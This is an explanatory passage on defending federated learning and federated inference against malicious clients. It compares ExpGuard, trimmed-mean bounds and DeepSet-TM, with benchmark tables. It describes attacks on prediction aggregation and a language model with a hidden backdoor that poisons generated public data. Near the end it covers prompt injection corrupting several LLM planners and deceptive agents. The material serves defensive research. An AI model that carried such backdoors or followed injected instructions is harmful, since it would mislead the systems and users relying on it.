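Roux and colleagues then designed attacks on FedDistill in which the malicious clients work together and see the honest predictions before sending their own. In the loss maximisation attack, the malicious clients put all their probability on the class that the honest clients consider least likely. In the class prior attack, they choose the class least similar to the honest clients' answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a ship. In the experiments, these similarities came from an already trained model, which a real attacker may not have.

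The server can replace the average with the geometric median or with Cronus's filter. Both judge each public image separately, so they ignore the fact that the same clients may be wrong on thousands of images. ExpGuard, the defence that Roux and colleagues propose, uses this information:

1. The server gives each client an outlier score $\sigma_i$ based on its predictions for the whole public dataset. In the best version, the score measures how far these predictions lie from the others along the direction of greatest spread.
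2. It multiplies the client's weight from the previous round by $e^{-\sigma_i}$.
3. It labels each image with the weighted average of the predictions.

Because the weights carry over from round to round, small differences in behaviour add up. Suppose nine of 20 clients are malicious and their scores are always 1 higher than the honest clients' scores. Their share of the total weight falls from 45% to 23% in the first round, 10% in the second and 4% in the third.

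The table shows accuracy on CINIC-10 with nine malicious clients out of 20. Without an attack, it was 80.2%.

| Attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus's filter | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random label | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Loss maximisation | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Class prior | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |

The new attacks do far more damage than random labels, and ExpGuard prevents most of that damage. Even with 100 classes, ExpGuard took only about 32 seconds to aggregate the predictions over all ten rounds.

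ExpGuard is weaker against attackers who blend in. In a variant called Hiding in Plain Sight, the malicious clients copy, for each image, whichever honest client's prediction would do the most harm. A rule that evaluates each image separately cannot reject the copied prediction without also rejecting the honest client's. Under the two disguised attacks, ExpGuard's accuracy fell to about 73% on CINIC-10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 66.8% to 49.3% under one attack and 46.4% under the other. Honest models probably make more mistakes with 100 classes, which gives attackers more mistakes to copy.

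The plain average withstood the disguised attacks slightly better than ExpGuard did. But a server cannot know which attack to expect, and ExpGuard's worst result on CINIC-10 was 27 points better than the plain average's worst. All these tests measured overall accuracy, so they do not show how well distillation resists backdoors.

### A relevant and clean public dataset

The student learns only from the public examples, so these have to resemble the cases it will face. Roux and colleagues had 100,000 suitable unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 but found none that worked for CIFAR-100. They tried a shrunken version of ImageNet and an extended version of CIFAR-100 with 30,000 images, but accuracy was poor with both, so they used the clients' own training images as the public dataset, which they admit is unrealistic. The CIFAR-100 results therefore show how the attacks and defences compare, but not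 whether the method would work on such a task in practice.

Lin and colleagues had more success with images from other collections, and even with artificially generated ones, though random noise worked badly. One likely reason for their greater success is that FedDF's student starts from the average of the clients' parameters, whereas Roux and colleagues train theirs from scratch in every round. They do this because the clients' early labels are poor, and a student that has learned from them does not fully recover. Starting from averaged parameters makes the student less dependent on the public data, but it also lets malicious clients manipulate those parameters.

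The public dataset can also carry an attack. Li, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, used a language model with a hidden backdoor to generate the public examples. In each class other than the attacker's target, 20% of the examples contained a trigger and were labeled as the target class. The clients trained on these examples first, then on their own data.

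With 50 clients and unevenly distributed data, the backdoor later worked on 86% of movie reviews containing the trigger, although no client was malicious. A conventional backdoor attack by a single client almost never worked in this setting. With five clients, the conventional attack worked 74% of the time, compared with 64% for the backdoor that needed no malicious client. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed in either case, so a normal test would not reveal the backdoor.

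This attack needs public examples with false labels. In FedDistill, the public images have no labels, and honest clients would label an image with a trigger correctly unless their models already had the backdoor. Their models could have it if the clients start from a contaminated pretrained model.

### Clients that keep their identities

ExpGuard's memory is useful only if the server can recognise each client from one round to the next, which Roux and colleagues assume. If attackers can register again under new names, they escape their bad records. The server would also have to decide how much weight to give newcomers. Honest clients' weights shrink too, because their outlier scores are rarely zero. With a score of 0.5 per round, an honest client's weight is 0.08 after five rounds, so a newcomer that started at 1 would count as much as 12 such clients.

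A malicious client could also keep its name and behave honestly until the final round. The server trains a new student in every round and deploys the last one, so the labels from that round matter most. In the example above, nine attackers who waited would still have 23% of the weight in the final round, compared with almost none if they had attacked from the start. Roux and colleagues' attacks do not use this strategy.

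### An honest majority on every example

Roux and colleagues assume that fewer than half the clients are malicious and that all honest clients' data come from the same distribution. Without the second assumption, honest clients may be in the minority on a particular example or wrong about it.

In the earlier example, 50 clients each have only two of the ten digits, so only ten of them have trained on 3s. When all 50 label a public image of a 3, the correct label gets at most about a fifth of the total probability, even though every client is honest. A robust rule may also treat the ten clients that trained on 3s as outliers.

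*Selective Knowledge Sharing for Privacy-Preserving Federated Distillation without A Good Teacher* (2023) proposes that each client estimate which public examples resemble its own data and send predictions only for those. The server then averages the predictions and discards any averages that are too uncertain. In tests on pneumonia detection and three image collections, the method improved accuracy considerably when clients' data differed.

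However, abstaining can make an attack easier. If the 40 clients without any 3s abstain, 11 malicious clients, only 18% of the federation, can outvote the ten that remain.

In *SVAFD* (2025), each client instead chooses whose predictions to learn from and keeps updating its choice according to the quality of those predictions. The tests included federations in which 60% of clients were malicious. A client may be able to cope with a malicious majority because it can judge others' predictions against its own data, much as a server can use a reference dataset. But a client with no examples of the digit 3 has little basis for judging others' predictions for that digit.

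### What one model cannot keep

The student takes much less compute to run than the ensemble but may be less accurate. Lin and colleagues found a negligible accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 but a gap of around 6% on ImageNet, which had many more classes than the public dataset.

The server also loses the certificate for each input, because the student is a single model, so there are no votes to count. The student's prediction depends on the labels of all the public examples, and a malicious client can influence every one of those labels.

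Certifying the labels themselves would help only in principle. Suppose the clients train separately and label the public dataset just once, by majority vote. The server can then calculate how many malicious clients it would take to change each label. If no label changes and training is exactly repeatable, the attack cannot affect the student or any of its answers. But this guarantee is only as strong as the closest vote. With 100,000 images, some votes will almost certainly be close enough for a single client to change the result. Discarding the close votes does not solve the problem, because attackers can influence which votes are close.

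One false label among 100,000 will probably do little harm in training, but this is not proven. In FedDistill, even honest clients' votes depend partly on the attackers after the first round, because every client starts from a student that learned partly from the attackers' labels.

Distillation also loses the disagreements among the ensemble's models. The server can treat a divided vote as a sign that an answer is uncertain or that someone may be attacking, whereas a student trained on false labels may be confidently wrong. If the server later discovers that a client was malicious, it can immediately remove that client's model from an ensemble of separately trained models. With distillation, it has to combine the remaining predictions again and train a new student.

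## Combining clients' predictions at the moment of use

A server can also leave the models with the clients, as in the experiments by Seo and colleagues, and combine only the predictions that the clients return for each new input. This suits hospitals that cannot share their models and companies that sell access to theirs. Seo and colleagues assumed that nobody manipulates a model. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement federated inference and studies what happens when some of the predictions are false.

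For each input, up to $f$ of the $n$ clients may return any list of probabilities, where $f$ is less than half of $n$. These can be different clients each time, so the server cannot rely on clients' past behaviour the way ExpGuard does and has to judge each set of answers separately. This assumption is cautious, because if the same clients keep cheating, a server that knows whom it asked could learn to ignore them.

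### The cost of false answers

Let $h_i(x)$ be client $i$'s genuine prediction for the input $x$, and let the rule $\psi$ turn $n$ predictions into one label. The ordinary risk $\mathcal R(\psi)$ is the share of inputs that the rule labels wrongly when all the answers are genuine. The robust risk also counts an input as wrong if false answers could make its label wrong:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{adv}}(\psi) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z \in \Gamma_f(x)} \mathbb 1\{\psi(z) \neq y\}\Big]$$

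Here $y$ is the correct label, and $\Gamma_f(x)$ contains every set of answers that differs from the genuine set for at most $f$ clients. The attacker can therefore choose the most useful clients to corrupt and the most harmful answers separately for each input.

Dhasade and colleagues compare the server's rule with a reference rule $\psi_o$ that sees only genuine answers, such as their plain average. The robustness gap is the share of inputs on which false answers can make the server's label differ from the reference label. The server's label can be wrong only if the reference label is wrong or the two labels differ, so

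$$\mathcal R_{\text{adv}}(\psi) \le \mathcal R(\psi_o) + \text{robustness gap}.$$

If the average of the genuine answers is wrong on 20% of inputs, and false answers can change the label on 15%, the robust risk is at most 35%. It may be lower, because some of the labels that attackers can change may already be wrong.

### A tiny error that changes the label

A very small error in the combined prediction can change the label, because the label depends only on which entry is largest. The obvious defence, replacing the average with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule such as the trimmed mean, can therefore fail even though its result is close to the honest average. Dhasade and colleagues show this with three clients, three classes and a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/6. The figures in brackets are for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

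| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Client B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Client C | 1/2 (0.50) | 1/2 − 3ε (0.47) | 3ε (0.03) |
| Average | 1/2 (0.50) | 1/2 − ε (0.49) | ε (0.01) |
| A nearby estimate | 1/2 − ε (0.49) | 1/2 (0.50) | ε (0.01) |

The estimate is only $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, or 0.014, away from the average, yet the label changes from "cat" to "dog". Making $\varepsilon$ smaller brings the estimate as close to the average as desired, but the label still changes.

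The example shows that a guarantee of closeness to the average does not by itself protect a label that barely won. It does not show that any particular rule fails. A label with a clear lead should be safer, and the main theorem makes this precise.

### How large the lead must be

The theorem uses the margin, which is the gap between the two largest entries of the average genuine prediction, and the disagreement $\sigma_x$. For each class, the clients' genuine probabilities have a standard deviation, and $\sigma_x$ is the largest of these.

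Suppose the server uses the trimmed mean and drops the $f$ highest and the $f$ lowest values for each class. The robustness gap is then at most the share of inputs for which

$$\text{margin} < 2\,(a+b)\,\sigma_x, \qquad a = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa n}{n-f}}, \quad b = \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}, \quad \kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right).$$

The term $a$ accounts for how far false answers can pull the trimmed mean from the average of the $n-f$ genuine answers that remain. The term $b$ accounts for the difference between that average and the average of all $n$ genuine answers, $f$ of which are missing. Together, $a$ and $b$ limit how far the probability of any class can move. The factor of 2 is there because the leading class can lose that much probability while the runner-up gains the same amount.

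With 17 clients and four false answers, $\kappa$ is about 3.85, $a$ is about 2.24 and $b$ is about 0.55, so the margin must exceed about 5.6 times the disagreement $\sigma_x$. The margin is at most 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an input whose $\sigma_x$ is above 0.18. If the average is 60% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", $\sigma_x$ must be below about 0.054, which means the clients' probabilities must typically be within about five percentage points of the average.

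A single model that confidently disagrees with the rest can violate the theorem's condition. Suppose 16 models predict "cat" with full confidence and one predicts "dog" with full confidence. The disagreement is 0.235, so the theorem requires a margin of 1.32, but the margin is only 0.88. In a simple vote, four false answers could at most change the count from 16–1 to 12–5, and "cat" would still win.

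The certificates for group models rest on the same kind of counting. Dhasade and colleagues set that approach aside because it requires control over training, but the server needs this control only to form the groups, not to count the votes. If each client is its own group, a label that leads by more than $2f$ votes is safe. The next table compares the theorem with this count when all 17 models assign probability 1 to a single class and those that disagree with the majority all predict the same wrong class.

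| False answers | Margin the theorem requires | Dissenters the theorem allows | Dissenters the vote count allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 σ | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.9 σ | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 5.6 σ | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 11.4 σ | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 59 σ | 0 | 0 |

In all these cases, the trimmed mean is as safe as the vote, so the theorem understates its robustness. But the theorem also covers uncertain predictions, and a hard vote ignores how certain the models are.

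The server can't use the theorem to check a single answer during an attack, because the margin and the disagreement are calculated from genuine predictions, which it may not have received. If the server combines predictions by voting, it can check a single answer, because the counting argument also works on the votes it receives.

The results followed the pattern the theorem predicts. When Dhasade and colleagues gave the clients more similar data, the ratio of margin to disagreement rose and the trimmed mean made fewer errors. More attackers led to more errors, especially when the clients' data were very different.

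Even when honest voters clearly outnumber malicious ones, the result depends on how many of the honest voters agree. *BRFID* (2026) describes an intrusion detector in which three clients each contribute 100 decision trees, simple classifiers that vote on whether network traffic is an attack. One client is malicious, and the paper attributes the ensemble's robustness to the 200 honest trees outvoting the 100 malicious ones. But if all the malicious trees call an attack harmless, more than 150 of the honest trees have to recognise it to outvote the malicious trees and the honest trees that miss it.

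### Learning the rule from examples

A fixed rule such as the trimmed mean treats every class and every pattern of answers in the same way. A trained rule might learn, for example, that models often confuse two particular classes. According to Dhasade and colleagues, earlier studies found that trained neural networks often combine predictions better than averaging does when nobody cheats. Their own rule, DeepSet-TM, makes such a network harder to attack. It has three steps:

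1. A small network, $\rho$, turns each client's list of probabilities into a summary, which is another list of numbers.
2. The server takes the trimmed mean of the summaries. With 17 clients and $f = 4$, it drops the four highest and four lowest values of each entry and averages the middle nine.
3. Another small network, $\mu$, turns the result into a probability for each class, and the server picks the most likely class.

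The order of the clients doesn't affect the combined prediction, because the same network processes every list and the trimmed mean ignores order. An attack in which hospital A sends one false list and hospital B another has the same effect if they swap lists. With four attackers among 17 clients, the server has to prepare for 2,380 possible groups of attackers instead of 57,120 ordered ones. However, the rule can't learn that a particular hospital is the most accurate on a rare disease.

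The server trains the two networks on labelled examples of its own, for which it also needs the clients' predictions. It uses adversarial training, which means that it attacks its own rule and then corrects it:

1. For each example, the server picks up to $f$ clients at random to play the attackers and gives them random answers.
2. It adjusts these answers in 50 small steps. Each step moves them in a direction that increases the rule's error, while keeping them valid lists of probabilities.
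3. It repeats this with other choices of attackers and adjusts the networks to reduce the largest error it found.

At each training step, Dhasade and colleagues tried 300 of the 3,213 ways to choose between one and four attackers from 17 clients. They used a plain average of the summaries during training and added the trimming only at prediction time, because trimming would have slowed every simulated attack. Even so, adversarial training increased the training time on CIFAR-10 from about a minute to 86 minutes.

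#### The guarantee for the learned rule

Dhasade and colleagues also prove a bound for DeepSet-TM. It has the same form as the theorem for the trimmed mean, but the margin is that of the network's output. The required margin becomes

$$2\sqrt2\,(a+b)\,L_\mu L_\rho\,\min\{1, \sqrt K\,\sigma_x\},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the same as before, $K$ is the number of classes, and the constants $L_\mu$ and $L_\rho$ limit how much each network can magnify a change in its input. Trimming has a clear benefit here. Without it, the bound depends on how far the false answers are from the genuine ones, so it allows for some damage even when all the honest clients agree exactly.

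The bound is even harder to satisfy than the one for the trimmed mean. With both constants equal to 1, ten classes, and four false answers out of 17, the disagreement has to be below 0.04. The theorem does not give the size of the constants for the trained networks.

The proof also treats each entry of a summary as if it depended only on the matching entry of the client's list, which the stated assumption does not ensure. Under that assumption, the bound needs an extra factor that grows with the summary's length. The bound does not need this factor if $L_\rho$ limits the change in the whole summary instead of in each entry. In either case, the evidence for DeepSet-TM comes mainly from experiments.

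### Accuracy under six attacks

The main experiments used 17 clients, four of them malicious, with moderately uneven data (α = 0.5). The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AG-News, which consists of news articles to sort by topic. Clients trained a small network from scratch for CIFAR-10 and adapted pretrained models for the other two.

The six attacks included the loss maximisation and class prior attacks that Roux and colleagues had used against distillation. In logit flipping, each attacker reverses its own prediction. Dhasade and colleagues designed the Strongest Inverted Attack (SIA), in which the attackers put all their probability on the most likely wrong class. One version of SIA uses the attacker's own prediction to pick this class, and another uses the server's. PGD-cw optimises the false predictions step by step against the server's rule, much like the simulated attacks in adversarial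 training.

The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across the six attacks.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.6% | 39.3% | 54.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.8% | 41.7% | 53.2% |
| Geometric median | 25.4% | 39.0% | 52.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
| DeepSet-TM | 48.2% | 49.6% | 77.5% |

DeepSet-TM beat the best fixed rule by 20.4, 4.7 and 22.2 percentage points. Its accuracy without attackers was 70.5% on CIFAR-10, 79.6% on CIFAR-100 and 86.2% on AG-News, so the strongest attack still lowered its accuracy by about 9 to 30 points.

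DeepSet-TM gives up little accuracy for this protection on CIFAR-100. Without attackers, the plain average reached 80.0%, the trimmed mean 77.8% and the median 73.6%. It gives up more on CIFAR-10, where a learned method called manifold projection reached 74.1%, 3.6 points more than DeepSet-TM. But manifold projection was the least robust of the learned methods.

*CoPur*, an earlier learned defence, tries to reconstruct the genuine answers before combining them. Because it works with logits, it was very sensitive to attackers who scaled up their logits, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to random guessing. DeepSet-TM avoids this problem by accepting only probabilities.

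### The attack that DeepSet-TM trained against

Most of DeepSet-TM's advantage comes from the PGD-cw attack. The server trained DeepSet-TM against the same kind of attack, while the fixed rules were not prepared for it. The next table shows DeepSet-TM's lead over the best fixed rule in worst-case accuracy, in percentage points, with and without PGD-cw. The data range from most uneven (α = 0.3) to least uneven (α = 0.8).

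| Dataset | α = 0.3, all six attacks | α = 0.3, without PGD-cw | α = 0.5, all six | α = 0.5, without PGD-cw | α = 0.8, all six | α = 0.8, without PGD-cw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6 | 4.6 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| AG-News | 22.2 | −3.1 | 22.2 | 3.4 | 15.2 | 2.8 |

Without PGD-cw, the lead is at most six points and sometimes disappears. Several of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Dhasade and colleagues also leave PGD-cw out when they compare DeepSet with and without adversarial training, because including it would be unfair to the versions that lack this training.

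The fixed rules are still weak against attackers who know the rule and can optimise against it. It is less certain that DeepSet-TM would withstand a different kind of optimised attack. On AG-News, its accuracy was 83.2% under PGD-cw but 77.5% under the much simpler class prior attack. A perfect optimiser would do at least as much damage as the class prior attack, because it could send the same answers, so PGD-cw doesn't find the strongest attack on DeepSet-TM. Running PGD-cw for up to three times as many steps did not lower the accuracy, but this may only mean that the search was stuck.

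The results for the plain average are also puzzling. False answers move an average furthest towards a wrong class when they give that class all their probability, as they do in SIA. Yet on CIFAR-10, PGD-cw reduced the average's accuracy to 24.6%, compared with 42.7% for the stronger version of SIA. SIA can pick the wrong target because the choice is based on the server's prediction before the attack, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The two tests may also differ in other ways, such as which clients were malicious.

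All these figures are also more favourable than those the earlier definition of robust risk would give. The tests apply each attack to all inputs and report the result of the most damaging attack, whereas the definition lets the attacker choose the best attack for each input. The worst-case accuracy of 48.2% on CIFAR-10 is therefore an upper limit on DeepSet-TM's true robust accuracy.

DeepSet-TM kept a modest lead over the best fixed rule when the four attackers used four different attacks at once. The lead was 4.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on AG-News.

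### More clients, and the value of each part

Dhasade and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 test with more uneven data (α = 0.3) and different numbers of clients. The table again shows worst-case accuracy.

| Clients | Malicious | Best fixed rule | DeepSet-TM | Lead without PGD-cw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 24.0% | 33.2% | 9.0 points |
| 17 | 4 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 6.0 points |
| 25 | 5 | 30.4% | 50.7% | 8.0 points |

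DeepSet-TM's lead on this task doesn't depend on PGD-cw, so it is the best evidence that the learned rule is useful. The effect of federation size is less clear, because the malicious share fell from 30% to 20% as the number of clients rose. That drop alone could explain why DeepSet-TM did better in larger federations.

On the same data with 17 clients, a DeepSet network with neither defence had a worst-case accuracy (excluding PGD-cw) of 30.8%. Trimming alone raised this to 55.0%, adversarial training alone to 54.1%, and both together to 56.7%. Trimming thus provided nearly all the benefit without lengthening training. Combining the defences helped more on CIFAR-10, where each alone raised accuracy from 32.1% to about 35.5% and both together raised it to 43.0%.

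Voting over random subsets of clients was less effective. In this method, the server drops four clients at random, combines the remaining clients' predictions, repeats this 100 times and takes the most common label. On CIFAR-100, a DeepSet network that used these random subsets instead of adversarial training reached 54.2%, compared with 56.7% for DeepSet-TM.

### What the server has to have and know

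DeepSet-TM needs a lot of labelled data for a rule that combines predictions. In the experiments, the server held 10% of each training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. The 17 clients shared the other 45,000, or about 2,650 each. The server had nearly twice as many labelled images as the average client, and 50 times as many as FLTrust uses by default.

The fixed rules use none of this data, so part of DeepSet-TM's lead may come from the labels. A server with 5,000 labelled images could train its own model, which no attacker could corrupt at prediction time, but the baselines don't include one. The server's examples also came from the same collection as the clients' data, so the experiments don't test the effect of unrepresentative server data, which made FLTrust much easier to attack.

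The clients' predictions must also be honest while the server trains the rule. The server creates training examples by adding false answers to predictions that are assumed to be honest, so a client that lies during training distorts the examples of normal behaviour. A client that tells the truth during training and lies later is less of a problem, as long as no input receives more than $f$ false answers.

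The server has to choose $f$ in advance, for both the trimming and the simulated attacks. If it sets $f$ to four and receives five false answers, one false value in each entry of the summary can survive the trimming. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that the number of compromised participants in a real system is neither fixed nor known. It can grow while the system runs, for example when a manipulated message spreads from one AI agent to another.

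Choosing a large $f$ to be safe also has drawbacks. With 17 clients, raising $f$ from four to five increases the margin that the trimmed-mean theorem requires from 5.6 to 7.7 times the disagreement, and discards ten of the 17 values for each class instead of eight. The drawbacks are greatest when honest clients differ. On CIFAR-100 with α = 0.3 and no attackers, the plain average reached 77.9%, the trimmed mean 74.0%, and the median, which uses only the middle value, 65.0%.

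### Language models from untrusted providers

Companies increasingly combine answers from several language models, and Dhasade and colleagues mention this as a reason to study federated inference. In their language experiment, however, the models only sort news articles into topics. A large language model usually answers in free text, which a server can't average or trim. Several studies from 2026 therefore apply robust rules to numerical scores, or let the models judge one another's answers.

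*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels of language-model judges that score other models' answers on four or five qualities. Such panels usually average the scores. Like a client in federated inference, a judge may fail on one question and work well on the next. It may refuse to answer, give almost everything top marks, or return text that the software can't read and records as zeros. Unreadable answers made up 3.4% of the scores on one benchmark, and 33% of the smallest judge's scores on that benchmark's multilingual questions.

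Acharya and colleagues replace the average with the geometric median. When they artificially corrupted scores, the improvement was largest for values far outside the scoring scale. A server could reject such values, as it can reject probabilities that don't add up to one. The more relevant improvement, about 19%, came when the false scores looked plausible for each quality but were unlikely in combination. When the judges' errors were only random noise around the right score, the plain average was better.

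The geometric median works only while most of the judges are right, and language models tend to fail on the same questions. Acharya and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 between their judges' failures. Suppose two of three judges each fail on 10% of questions. Both would fail on 1% of questions if their failures were independent, but on 5.5% if the correlation were 0.5. On those questions, the third judge is outnumbered even if it is right. Most judges can therefore be wrong about a given question even when the average failure rate is well below one half.

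*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) applies the median and the trimmed mean to a similar problem. There, independent computers run language models for users, and other participants, called evaluators, score the results. A malicious evaluator corresponds to a malicious client in federated learning.

Models can also choose among text answers without a central server. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each language-model agent writes an answer, sends it to its neighbours and scores the answers it receives from them. It discards the $F$ lowest-scoring ones, where $F$ is the assumed number of unreliable neighbours, and revises its own answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for several rounds. The method filters answers by their apparent quality instead of their distance from the majority, so it can keep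 a correct answer that is unusual. But it relies on each agent to recognise a good answer, and a persuasive false answer could score well.

Unusual answers are more common when the agents have different information. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) studies agents that each read a different part of the evidence and exchange internal model states instead of text. An honest specialist can then be an outlier, like the hospital with the rare disease, and a robust rule may discard the only answer based on the relevant document.

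Using several providers makes shared failures less likely but does not rule them out. *Decentralized Intent-Based Multi-Robot Task Planner with LLM Oracles on Hyperledger Fabric* (2026) sends each request to four models, from Mistral AI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and combines the plans they propose for a group of robots. It assumes that at most one provider is malicious, either because someone has fine-tuned its model to cause harm or because of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the model's input). The assumption is plausible if an attacker has to break into each provider separately. But if the hidden instructions are in the user's request, all four models receive them, so a single attack may corrupt several plans.
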